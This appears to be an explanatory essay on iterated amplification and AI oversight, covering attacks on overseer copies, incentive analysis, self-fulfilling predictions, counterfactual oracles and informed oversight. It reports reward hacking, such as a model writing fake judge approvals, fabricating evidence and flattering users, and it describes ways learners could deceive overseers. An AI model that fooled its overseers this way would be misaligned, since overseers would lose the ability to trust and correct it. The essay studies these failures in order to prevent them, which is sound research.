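This reversal can happen because the training loss is smallest when the learner's probability for each answer matches how often the team gives it. If the team answers "5" to a question 80% of the time and "2" the rest of the time, the learner should give "5" a probability of 0.8. A learner that always outputs its most likely answer will then output "5" every time, which removes the team's mistakes, while one that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities will keep making them. The mistakes also have to be irregular, because if the team always gives the same wrong answer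 to a question, the learner will learn that answer.

This result is encouraging but limited. Möhn said that most of his other findings either confirmed that he understood the program or were useless because of his own errors. He never got results with reinforcement learning. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he writes that the funding covered nine months and that two other funds then turned him down. His notes include an analysis of how to do the conversion, so someone could still run the experiment, but for now only the argument supports Christiano's expectation about rewards.

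### Inputs chosen because they mislead

A learner with an average failure rate of 1% might have a 1% chance of failing on each question, or it might always fail on one question in a hundred. A majority vote among three copies would nearly eliminate the failures in the first case but wouldn't reduce them in the second. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the failure rate on that question to 65%.

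Rare errors matter most when something selects the question. If questions arrive at random, a learner that always fails on one question in a billion is close to perfect. But someone who has found that question and can ask it at will can make the learner fail every time.

Christiano uses the term "attack" for a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. His *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group. Showing the argument to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs. A persuaded copy might also pass the argument up the tree in its answer. An attack does not need a human attacker, because training with rewards can itself search for outputs that mislead the overseer.

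Security amplification is Christiano's name for combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. In his method, each copy reads only a piece of the message and passes on references to pieces it has not read. In one of his examples, an agent breaks down whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could learn that the sentence has three words, and three others could each answer questions about one word. The group could then work out what the sentence means without any copy reading all of it. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which the copies can make harder by varying their wording at random.

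The general argument needs a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagines a person who thinks up questions by many harmless methods, some of them random. If μ(Q) is the chance that the person comes up with Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Common questions are therefore simple and strange ones are complex. Let k₀ be the complexity of the simplest questions, which nobody can split further, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k₀ is below k_A, and splitting always produces simpler pieces, the group can break any dangerous question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than k_A, and an attack on a group made of such groups should have to be more complex still.

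A subquestion is simpler than the original question if many other questions would also lead to it. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, Christiano's definition requires only that the original account for less than 1/32 of the occasions on which people would ask the subquestion. This means that the subquestion leaves out about five bits of information about where it came from. Christiano did not think he had found the right definition, and he presented the calculation as a sketch of how a proof might go.

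Persuasive but wrong arguments are harder to guard against, because somebody eventually has to judge whether a conclusion follows. Christiano suggests that a copy could read a summary of how the group reached its verdict and consider whether those steps should have convinced anyone. An argument could still be designed to pass that check, a check of that check, and so on. He finds it hard to think of a plausible example, but accepts that one would limit how secure the method could become.

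### How much the overseer may read

Splitting messages this finely changes the expert's job. A high-bandwidth overseer can read freely for perhaps fifteen minutes to a day and looks at whatever the copies send back. Ought's volunteers are close to being high-bandwidth overseers. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short messages from a limited set and passes everything else along unread.

Short messages are useful because people can test them. Christiano estimated that someone writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about two million. He thought that people looking for weak spots might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as people writing questions at random, which would make a test equivalent to 100 million (10⁸) random questions feasible. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and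 fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and was unsure where in between attacks would begin to appear.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. With only 10⁸ possible messages, developers could record a person's response to every one instead of sampling, then replace the person with a lookup table. At Christiano's pace, 500 people could respond to all of them in a year.

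Random tests of a larger set are much less reassuring. If a failure occurs on one random input in a billion, 100 million random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that failures this rare can become much more common when the inputs change, and that an attacker changes them on purpose.

A system with a low-bandwidth overseer loses skills that people have but cannot explain. Wei Dai's example is translation. A bilingual person can read a whole sentence and translate it well without being able to explain the rules they used. If no copy may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and advise the user to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. He hopes the system could still learn to use dictionaries and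 human translators well, although deciding when to trust them brings back some of the risk.

Christiano had some evidence that short messages can carry more than one might think. He played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows. A player might say it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meet at a certain angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may check. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, and concluded that amplification could probably classify images by following such a tree in reverse. But the players had seen the picture before they chose which features to mention, just as Ought's experts had read the film reviews. A low-bandwidth team would have to find those features without any member seeing the whole picture.

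A high-bandwidth overseer keeps these skills and can use common sense, but is exposed to any argument, threat or trick short enough to read in a day. The risk grows with the number of copies, since one compromised copy may be enough to mislead the rest. Developers therefore have to choose between an overseer they can test thoroughly and one who can do most of what people can do.

Keeping messages short does not stop an expert from splitting a question badly. In an example of Christiano's, an expert asks what the user wants and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues its own rough description of the user's wishes, even where the description is wrong and the user would object. Whoever writes the procedure has to understand this danger in advance, which Christiano thought would take theoretical progress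 as well as good sense. He later added a note to his original proposal that this way of splitting messages clearly could not work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on whether anything tries to exploit them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives what it calls subjective ratings of a system's ability and incentive to exploit the AI helper used to align it. For amplification with imitation, it rates the ability high, the incentive low and the overall risk medium. For debate and recursive reward modelling, where the helper's judgement becomes a score to maximise, it rates the ability medium but the incentive and overall risk high.

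## Incentives of a learner that copies the amplified overseer

A learner trained to copy the amplified team arguably has little incentive to change anyone's mind, because it scores well simply by matching the team's answer. This argument holds for a single training update but is weaker over a whole training run, because the learner's answers feed into the team's later answers, which become the learner's later targets.

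### Tracing influence with arrows

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the score the decision-maker tries to raise, and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means the first affects the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows when it chooses.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to get fitter. In the diagram, arrows run from calories and physical activity to fitness. The system cannot measure activity, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker, which depends on activity, and a dotted arrow runs from the step count to the calorie recommendation.

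Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a rule for finding incentives in such drawings. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to that thing and on to its score:

decision → thing → score

One example is a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. A safer design would score the system on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Posts would still affect the user's opinions, but those changes would no longer affect the score.

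An incentive can exist only if the chain is present, and the diagram does not show how strong that incentive is. The result also relies on an accurate diagram, since leaving out an arrow hides any incentive that depends on it.

### How the diagrams treat amplification

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the main safety proposals of the time as causal influence diagrams. In its diagram of supervised learning, the question affects both the system's answer and the correct label, and the score depends on whether these match. No arrow runs from the answer to the label, because someone produced the labels independently. A photograph labelled "cat" keeps its label whatever the classifier outputs, so the classifier gains nothing by influencing the people who label photographs. After training, nobody scores the system, but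 it still acts as if its answers did not affect the labels.

Their diagram of supervised amplification is similar, but the label is now Â, the answer that a person produces with help from an earlier system X<sub>k</sub>. The new system X<sub>k+1</sub> gives its own answer A, and its score depends on how well A matches Â. No arrow runs from A to Â, so the new system has no incentive to influence the person or the earlier system.

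The diagram covers one round. Everitt and colleagues considered treating the earlier systems as decision-makers too, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. Leaving them out as decision-makers is reasonable for a single round, since X<sub>k+1</sub> cannot change answers that X<sub>k</sub> has already given. But X<sub>k+1</sub> supplies the subanswers in the next round, and in the 2018 algorithm the rounds overlap. A diagram of the whole run would therefore need an arrow from the learner's current answers to its later targets.

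A human expert would add another causal path from the learner's answers to its later targets. The expert reads the answers, and H' learns from records of how the expert responds. An answer that changes the expert's beliefs or habits will also change later records and, through H', later targets. The 2018 experiments could not have this problem because their expert was a short program with fixed rules.

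### What a single update rewards

Let q(A) be the probability that the amplified team gives answer A to some question, and let p<sub>θ</sub>(A) be the probability that the learner gives it. The learner's average loss on that question is

L = −Σ q(A) · log p<sub>θ</sub>(A)

An update changes θ in the direction that lowers L. The program treats the team's answer as fixed data, so it computes

∇L = −Σ q(A) · ∇log p<sub>θ</sub>(A)

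Every term concerns how the learner's own probabilities change. If the program also took account of how θ affects the team's answers, through the subanswers, there would be a second part:

−Σ ∇q(A) · log p<sub>θ</sub>(A)

This part would reward the learner for steering the team towards answers the learner already expects. Machine-learning researchers call leaving this part out a stop-gradient. The essay *Partial Agency* compares it to a game player who picks the best strategy against the other players while ignoring that they know the strategy and have adapted to it.

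The permutation task shows what the missing part could do. The expert computes σ⁵(x) from two of the learner's squares and a final lookup of σ. If the learner answered "1" to every question about squares, the team would give σ(1) as the fifth power of every number, which is much easier to learn than the real fifth powers. If the update included the missing part, training might favour some wrong squares because they make the targets easier to learn. The actual update only penalises wrong squares, because the expert can work out squares without the learner and keeps supplying correct targets for them.

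L is lowest when p<sub>θ</sub> equals q, whether or not the team's answers are true. Suppose the learner has read the whole design document for a bridge and could point out a flaw that the expert never asked about. If the team's answer doesn't mention the flaw, mentioning it raises the learner's loss. A learner that copies the team therefore has no incentive either to mislead the expert or to volunteer information.

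*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and as hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. In amplification, an incentive to make later targets easier can be present over the whole run but hidden from each update.

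### Answers that support themselves

Even without an incentive to change its later targets, a learner can keep giving wrong answers because its own subanswers support them. Suppose the expert judges whether enough people will ride a new tram line by asking whether developers will build flats near the stations, and judges whether developers will build by asking whether enough people will ride. The answers are consistent if both are "yes" or both are "no". Whichever pair the learner starts with, the expert will use its subanswers to produce the same pair as targets, so the loss can be zero even if the answers are wrong.

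The paper's shortest-path task contains a milder version of this. To find the first step from x to y, the expert asks the learner for that same step, which gives one candidate. The second candidate is another answer from the learner half the time and a random neighbour of x the other half. The expert takes whichever candidate is closer to y.

Suppose x has two neighbours, a and b, and the best route goes through a. Suppose also that the learner judges distances correctly but always answers b. The team then finds a only when it picks a random neighbour and that neighbour is a, which happens a quarter of the time. If the learner always gives its most likely answer, it will keep answering b, because three quarters of its targets are still b.

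If the learner instead picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, the mistake dies out. Let u be the chance that it answers b. The team answers b only if both candidates are b, so the learner's next value of u is

u′ = u · (½u + ¼)

If the learner copies the team's proportions exactly each time, the share of wrong answers falls from 100% to 75%, 47%, 23%, 8% and then 2%. Always giving the most likely answer would keep a mistake that the learner had already made, whereas with Möhn's noisy overseer it would remove occasional mistakes.

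The real task drew a new graph for each example, so a lasting mistake would have to be a bad rule, such as preferring neighbours with many connections. The learner solved the task, which suggests that the random neighbours provided enough correction. The tram questions have no comparable source of correction, so an expert would have to correct lasting mistakes with outside evidence, such as how many people ride similar lines elsewhere.

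### Selecting among training runs

If several sets of answers can support themselves, how developers choose among them matters. Developers usually train a model more than once, trying different settings and keeping the best result. This choice can depend on effects that are not used in any individual update.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of this. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A learner that responds only to its current error should never increase that error to make the next prediction easier.

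The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward, but a learner that always defects scores −½ each round, while one that always cooperates scores 0. The researchers trained the learners only on the current round's reward, so a learner that cooperates has picked up an incentive its training was supposed to hide.

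With ordinary training, the learners almost never gave up present performance for future performance in either test. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. When this was added with large populations, the learners often did give up present performance for future performance, even though the loss and the reward had not changed.

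This happened even when the program selected learners after every step, so the outer process did not need a longer time horizon than the learners. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to do well when the program compares scores.

The same correlation can matter without an outer process. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. A learner that mostly repeats its last move mostly gets −½ when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperating can look better. In 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time, though only when the researchers gave it a bad first memory of defecting and a favourable starting position. Supervised amplification doesn't estimate the value of actions this way, so it should not fail for the same reason.

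The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Selecting the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Soon nearly all the users were of one type. Selection caused extra change only once recommenders were more than about 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that articles change people's interests, so it shows that selection can exploit this effect but not how large the effect is in real life.

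If developers compared several amplification runs by how well each learner matched its own amplified team, they would favour learners whose subanswers make the team predictable. In the 2018 tasks, for example, a learner that constantly contradicts itself would turn many of its targets into "?", which is very easy to match. Christiano and colleagues could use correct answers to choose their training settings, but developers would have none for a task beyond human scale.

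*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a requirement called consequence-invariant training for AI systems that only make predictions. The effects of a predictor's answers must not feed back into its training, and developers must not select a predictor for those effects. For amplification, this would mean comparing all candidate learners on the same targets, built with subanswers from a learner that is not a candidate.

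Krueger and colleagues tried a related remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the future easier then benefits whichever learner comes next. This reduced unwanted behaviour in the two small tests to close to the ordinary level, although with ten learners and selection at every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not help in the news simulation, where the copies of the environment diverged and the best recommendations differed between them. In amplification, one run could supply the subanswers for another run's targets, but two learners with the same unwanted behaviour would still make each other's targets easy.

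### Predictions that change the outcome

In the 2018 scheme, the learner is trained to copy the amplified overseer's answers, so later events don't affect its score. That would change if developers also trained it on outcomes, for example by checking its forecast of tram ridership against ticket sales. If the city published the forecast, it might affect how many people moved near the line, and so the ticket sales used to score the learner.

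*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict. It writes D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining then alternates between fitting the model to the data and deploying it, which changes the data. Amplification alternates in the same way, but the change is intentional because a better learner is supposed to produce better targets. Convergence shows only that the answers fit the data they produce, and more than one set of answers may do so.

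Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer. If the system announces a 10% chance, money stays away and 10% turns out to be right. If it announces 90%, money arrives and that is right too. A prediction p is self-consistent if

P(success | the system announces p) = p

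Both numbers pass, so the system cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Heitzig worries that whatever rule it uses to choose gives it a way to steer the founder's future.

A predictor asked about several options can also score better by steering people to one whose outcome is easier to predict. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, discusses a predictor whose score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose one option has a 50% chance of a good result and another has 25%. An honest predictor leads people to the first option and scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, people take the second, and it scores −0.56 on average, because a result with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Hudson's remedy is to have two predictors and score each by how much it outperforms the other. Steering people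 to a more predictable option then raises both predictors' raw scores equally, so neither gains. This worked in a small artificial environment.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a different repair. An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Their counterfactual oracle usually receives a reward of zero, and people read its answer after it has shut down. Occasionally, at random, an erasure happens. The program then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true result F and scores the answer o against it. With I = 1 for an erasure and I = 0 otherwise, the reward can be

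R = −I · (F − o)²

The oracle's best answer is therefore the average value of F when nobody reads its prediction. In the diagrams, the chain from answer to world to score is broken in both cases, because nothing affects the score when people read the answer, and the answer cannot affect the world when the score counts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read the prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 would earn 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions, but not on those that people read.

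Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read it. He proposes that the system report a range, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule that leaves the system no discretion. Under certain assumptions, the range runs from the result with no prediction to a self-consistent result. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5 if people respond to a range as they would to some single number inside it. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting either number alone, but it may be too wide to help an investor.

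The counterfactual oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. The oracle works only for questions that someone can later check. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning.

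A further condition is that nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. In amplification, a team of copies violates this condition by default, since the expert can ask another copy when one copy's answer is missing.

For most questions, though, supervised amplification already resembles the case in which nobody reads the answer, because the team answers Q without seeing the learner's answer to Q. The shortest-path task is an exception, because the expert asks the learner the original question and tries to improve on its answer. Developers could prevent the expert from asking that question, but then the expert would have no candidate answer to improve.

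### Copies without office politics

Christiano and colleagues write that copies need no management of "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This holds only if a copy has no stake in the outcome. An employee asked to estimate the cost of a tram line may care whether the line goes ahead. For a copy not to care, its training must score the estimate only against what the amplified team would have estimated.

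In the 2018 algorithm, every subquestion the learner has to answer also appears as a training question with its own target, and the final answer doesn't affect the learner's score on it. Rewarding subanswers that led to a highly rated final answer could teach the copies to be more helpful, but it would also give a copy that estimates costs an incentive to produce whatever figure leads to the highest-rated final answer.

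The remark also assumes that the training questions cover the subquestions. If they leave out interest rates, a copy has no incentive to mislead when asked about them, but its training doesn't reward correct answers either. The remark also requires that developers don't give the learner a stake in the effects of its answers again, either by selecting learners that make their own teams predictable or by training on outcomes that the answers helped to cause.

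Under these conditions the remark is right about what the training rewards, but the copies may still act as if they had an interest in the verdict. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from forbidding it, since it may still occur by accident. The network might also acquire aims that its training never rewarded, and all the copies would then share them.

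### When the learner cannot keep up

Imitation has a drawback even when all of this goes well. Suppose a skilled person stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. A clumsier robot would knock the tower over every time if it stacked quickly, but it could succeed by working slowly. Because the person never works slowly, a robot trained to imitate them has no example of the slow method to copy. It will tend to stack quickly and fail, which at least resembles the 1% of cases in which the person's tower falls.

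The same can happen with answers. Suppose the team can multiply two ten-digit numbers exactly, but the learner can work out only the first few digits of the product in one pass. "About 3 × 10¹⁹" would be a useful answer, but the team never writes "about", so the loss penalises any probability the learner gives to that word. Training therefore teaches the learner to write out every digit, even though it guesses most of them. Developers could still detect the uncertainty from the learner's probabilities, because a well-trained network should give each possible value of an unknown digit a probability of about one in ten. But an expert who sees only the finished number could use it in the next calculation without knowing that most of its digits are guesses.

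Amplification eases the problem by keeping the team only modestly ahead of the learner. But the team keeps improving while the network stays the same size, so the gap can widen in later rounds. One proposed remedy is to train another model to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and use its judgements to help the expert work in a way the learner can copy. Working this way may be harder than doing the task itself, since the expert has to understand what the learner cannot do. By contrast, a robot that scored a point for each standing tower could discover the slow method by trial and error, without a demonstration.

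## Incentives of a learner rewarded by the amplified overseer

In what Christiano calls direct supervision, the overseer estimates how good each output is, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. A learner trained this way can discover that "about 3 × 10¹⁹" earns a higher rating than a long number made mostly of guesses.

Developers usually prefer ratings to demonstrations when nobody can demonstrate the task, when rating is cheaper, or when they want a system that outperforms its demonstrators. Christiano did not see how developers could stay competitive using only imitation, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. A reader objected that none of the usual reasons for preferring ratings seems to apply to amplification, since the amplified team can already answer at the level the learner should reach.

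Ratings from a whole team take a lot of computation, but the team doesn't have to rate every answer. If a rating takes ten times as much computation as an answer, rating one answer in a hundred adds only a tenth to the computation needed for answering. A reward model can predict the other ratings, although the learner can then also get reward from the reward model's mistakes.

### What a rating rewards

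Let U(a) be how good an output a really is, and let R(a) be the overseer's rating. Then

R(a) = U(a) + e(a)

where e(a) is the overseer's error. Training raises R, and a rise in e counts for as much as a rise in U. An overseer that is equally harsh on everything does little damage, because the order of the outputs stays the same. The damage comes from errors that favour bad outputs over good ones.

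*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined AI judges' mistakes in 20 set-ups. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the mistakes were cases where the judge accepted a wrong answer. A judge that saw arguments only from the model defending an answer tended to accept any plausible argument.

Flattery is a simple case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the standard idealised form of this training, the new probability of a response y is proportional to

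(old probability of y) × exp(β·r(y))

where r(y) is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, that agreeing earns 0.6 and that correcting the user earns 0.5. At β = 10, the model agrees 40% of the time. At β = 50, it agrees 97% of the time. A small bias in the ratings has become almost the model's only behaviour.

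Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach with a small language model that plays a prosecutor, choosing what evidence to show a judge and earning rewards for moving the judge towards conviction. Plain reinforcement learning often made the model fabricate and misrepresent evidence. Penalties for these tactics suppressed many of them, and the model could still change the judge's mind. Both remedies depend on somebody recognising the bad behaviour, which an overseer with a blind spot for it cannot do.

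The effect also appears when nobody asks a model to persuade. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after training on human feedback, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims, and more often misled with literally true statements. In an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, described in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), performance as people perceived it rose by 9.4, while a measure of true performance fell by 1.8.

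*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger model learned to exploit a weaker judge. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite, without an answer key, as the judge. The model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

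The model had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as though the judge had already approved the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs did this. It also declared some problems flawed and skipped steps in an authoritative tone. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### When the best-rated answer is the best answer

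The learner's incentive to be honest depends on what the overseer knows. An amplified overseer should be more capable than the learner, but it may still lack a particular fact it needs to see through such tricks.

Let K<sub>L</sub> be everything the learner knows and K<sub>O</sub> everything the overseer knows. The overseer's rating is its best estimate of the output's value:

R(a) = E[U(a) | K<sub>O</sub>]

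The learner doesn't know the rating in advance. The best it can do is to choose the output with the highest expected rating, given what it knows:

E[R(a) | K<sub>L</sub>] = E[ E[U(a) | K<sub>O</sub>] | K<sub>L</sub> ]

If K<sub>O</sub> includes everything in K<sub>L</sub>, the right-hand side equals E[U(a) | K<sub>L</sub>] by the law of iterated expectations, which implies that a person's best guess at what a better-informed person would guess is their own best guess. The learner then gets the highest expected rating by choosing the output it expects to be best.

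Suppose the learner proposes a tram route, and only the overseer has seen the soil survey. The learner assigns a 70% probability to the soil being firm. The overseer will rate the route 0.9 if the soil is firm and 0.2 if it isn't. The learner's expected rating is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which is also its estimate of how good the route is. The learner cannot gain by exploiting the survey, because it has no access to the survey's results.

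The derivation assumes that the learner and the overseer reason correctly from the same starting probabilities, and that the overseer reports its real estimate. The overseer needs only the knowledge relevant to the output, so it can rate a tram route without knowing everything the learner knows about chess.

### A copied picture

Christiano illustrates how this fails with a learner that has to draw an original picture. The learner copies an existing picture and changes a few details. It only had to look at one picture to do this, but even an overseer much cleverer than the learner would have to consider every existing picture to be sure that the result is not a copy.

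Suppose the learner can draw an original picture worth 0.6. It can also copy an obscure picture that would be worth 0.9 if it were original but is worth nothing as a copy. The overseer thinks about one in ten pictures this good are copies, so it rates the copied picture 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| | Overseer's rating | True value, as far as the learner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Draw an original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
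| Copy the obscure picture | 0.81 | 0 |

The overseer's estimate is reasonable given that it lacks information about where the picture came from. The learner has this information, so the rating it expects no longer matches its own estimate of the picture's true value, and copying scores higher.

If the overseer became more suspicious and thought that more than a third of such good pictures were copies, it would rate them below 0.6, and the learner would no longer gain by copying. But an original of the same quality would get the same low rating, so a learner that later became able to draw one would have no incentive to do so.

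Greater intelligence may not help an overseer evaluate a learner's output. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives an example based on a one-way function, which scrambles its input in a practically irreversible way. If a scrambled string is valuable only when the original input began with 111, whoever chose the input knows the string's value, but even a much cleverer overseer does not.

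Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that the overseer knows everything the learner knows that is relevant to the quality of its output. Christiano's examples include a forged drawing, which few people would worry about, and a system that defends a computer network and gets a high reward when no attack seems to have happened. An observer can learn almost nothing from watching a stream of bits cross an interface. If the system understands the bits and the overseer doesn't, the system may score as well by letting an attack through and hiding it as by stopping it.

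Christiano thinks an overseer that rejected anything it didn't fully understand would give up too much, because some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to find. The overseer also can't sort actions into those it understands and those it doesn't, since it understands some consequences of almost any action but not others.

### Checking, and paying for explanations

An overseer that only sometimes catches a copy can compensate with a large penalty. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, and quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that punishments should be more severe the less certain they are.

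If the overseer compares each drawing with 100,000 of the world's ten million pictures (an invented figure), it finds the source of a copy 1% of the time. A penalty of about 80 then makes the expected score for copying negative. If the chance of detection were one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 810,000. The learner would be penalized only once in around a million copies, so training might finish before it had learned anything from the penalties. With a penalty that large, wrongly flagging one original in a million would lower the average score of honest drawings by 0.81, more than the 0.6 they earn.

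A more direct remedy is to show the overseer how the learner produced its output. If the learner's network accessed a particular painting while drawing, developers can record this and tell the overseer. The record is much less useful if the network memorised the painting during training, because information about the painting is then spread across the network's parameters and someone has to know how to interpret them.

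The learner could also explain its own work. Developers would add a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's rating. The trouble is that an honest explanation can lower the rating. If the learner names the picture it copied, its rating drops from 0.81 to 0, and it receives some bonus b. Assume that an original drawing has nothing surprising to explain and earns only its 0.6:

- If b is less than 0.81, the learner does best by copying and keeping quiet.
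- If b is more than 0.81, the learner does best by copying and admitting it.

No value of b makes the original drawing the best choice. A large bonus makes the learner tell the truth, but it also rewards the learner for doing things it can then confess.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes an overseer that remembers all earlier explanations. It uses them to rate each output before reading the accompanying explanation, and it rewards only information it could not already have worked out. The first time the learner copies the obscure picture and says so, it receives a reward of 0.81 + b. The second time, the overseer recognises the copying and gives no reward for either the picture or the explanation, so drawing an original scores best. Each output is a separate episode, so the learner has no incentive to do badly now to score better later.

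This works only if one explanation exposes many tricks. The explanation "I copied picture 4,017" does not stop the learner from copying picture 4,018, so with ten million pictures the overseer could have to reward ten million separate explanations. A description of how to recognise a copy would be far more useful, but the learner would be rewarded for it only once, which makes giving such a description hard to learn. Saunders also points out that a learner may be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it, and that nobody could detect the trick in the meantime.

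The entry on Arbital shows which explanations need no such bonus. If a learner fills in part of a sudoku, the overseer may be unable to tell whether those numbers fit a full solution. The learner can prove that they do by showing the solution, and it gains by doing so. If the learner instead has to draw a cat with no hidden message, it has no short proof that a message is absent. A learner that hid a message could prove it was there, but doing so would lower its rating.

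### An overseer that knows what the learner knows

Amplification can split some of these problems among copies of the learner. If each copy compares the new drawing with 1,000 existing ones, 10,000 copies can cover all ten million. The expert can then examine any match personally, which removes most false alarms. Rating one drawing this way takes a great deal of computation, but it lets a team find out something that none of its members knew at the start.

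Copies of the learner may have memorized the same pictures, so the expert could ask one of them what the drawing resembles. But if the copy was also trained on ratings, it will have learned to answer such questions honestly only if its own overseer could detect dishonest answers. The argument therefore has to hold in every round of training, starting with the first.

Searching through pictures is also unusually easy to divide into smaller tasks. A trained network has learned many regularities from its data and may use them without being able to produce a description of them. The team can miss one of these regularities even if it has far more computing power than the learner.

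Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define an overseer that misses nothing. He calls the property ascription universality because the definition has to ascribe beliefs to programs that may never state any. One finds out what the overseer believes by asking it, and what the supervised program believes by any reasonable method. For example, one might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (moves).

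Now take someone who has to decide whether to trust the overseer. Write 𝔼 for this person's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's, and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the learner. The overseer's beliefs dominate the learner's if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the person hears that the overseer gives a drawing a 90% chance of being original, while the learner's inner workings imply 5%. If the overseer dominates the learner, the person still says 90%. That makes sense only if the person is confident that the overseer has already taken account of whatever the learner noticed.

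For any fixed overseer, some programs will be too complex, so Christiano considers a family of overseers, A[C], that grows with the program C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every program C, under any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to C.

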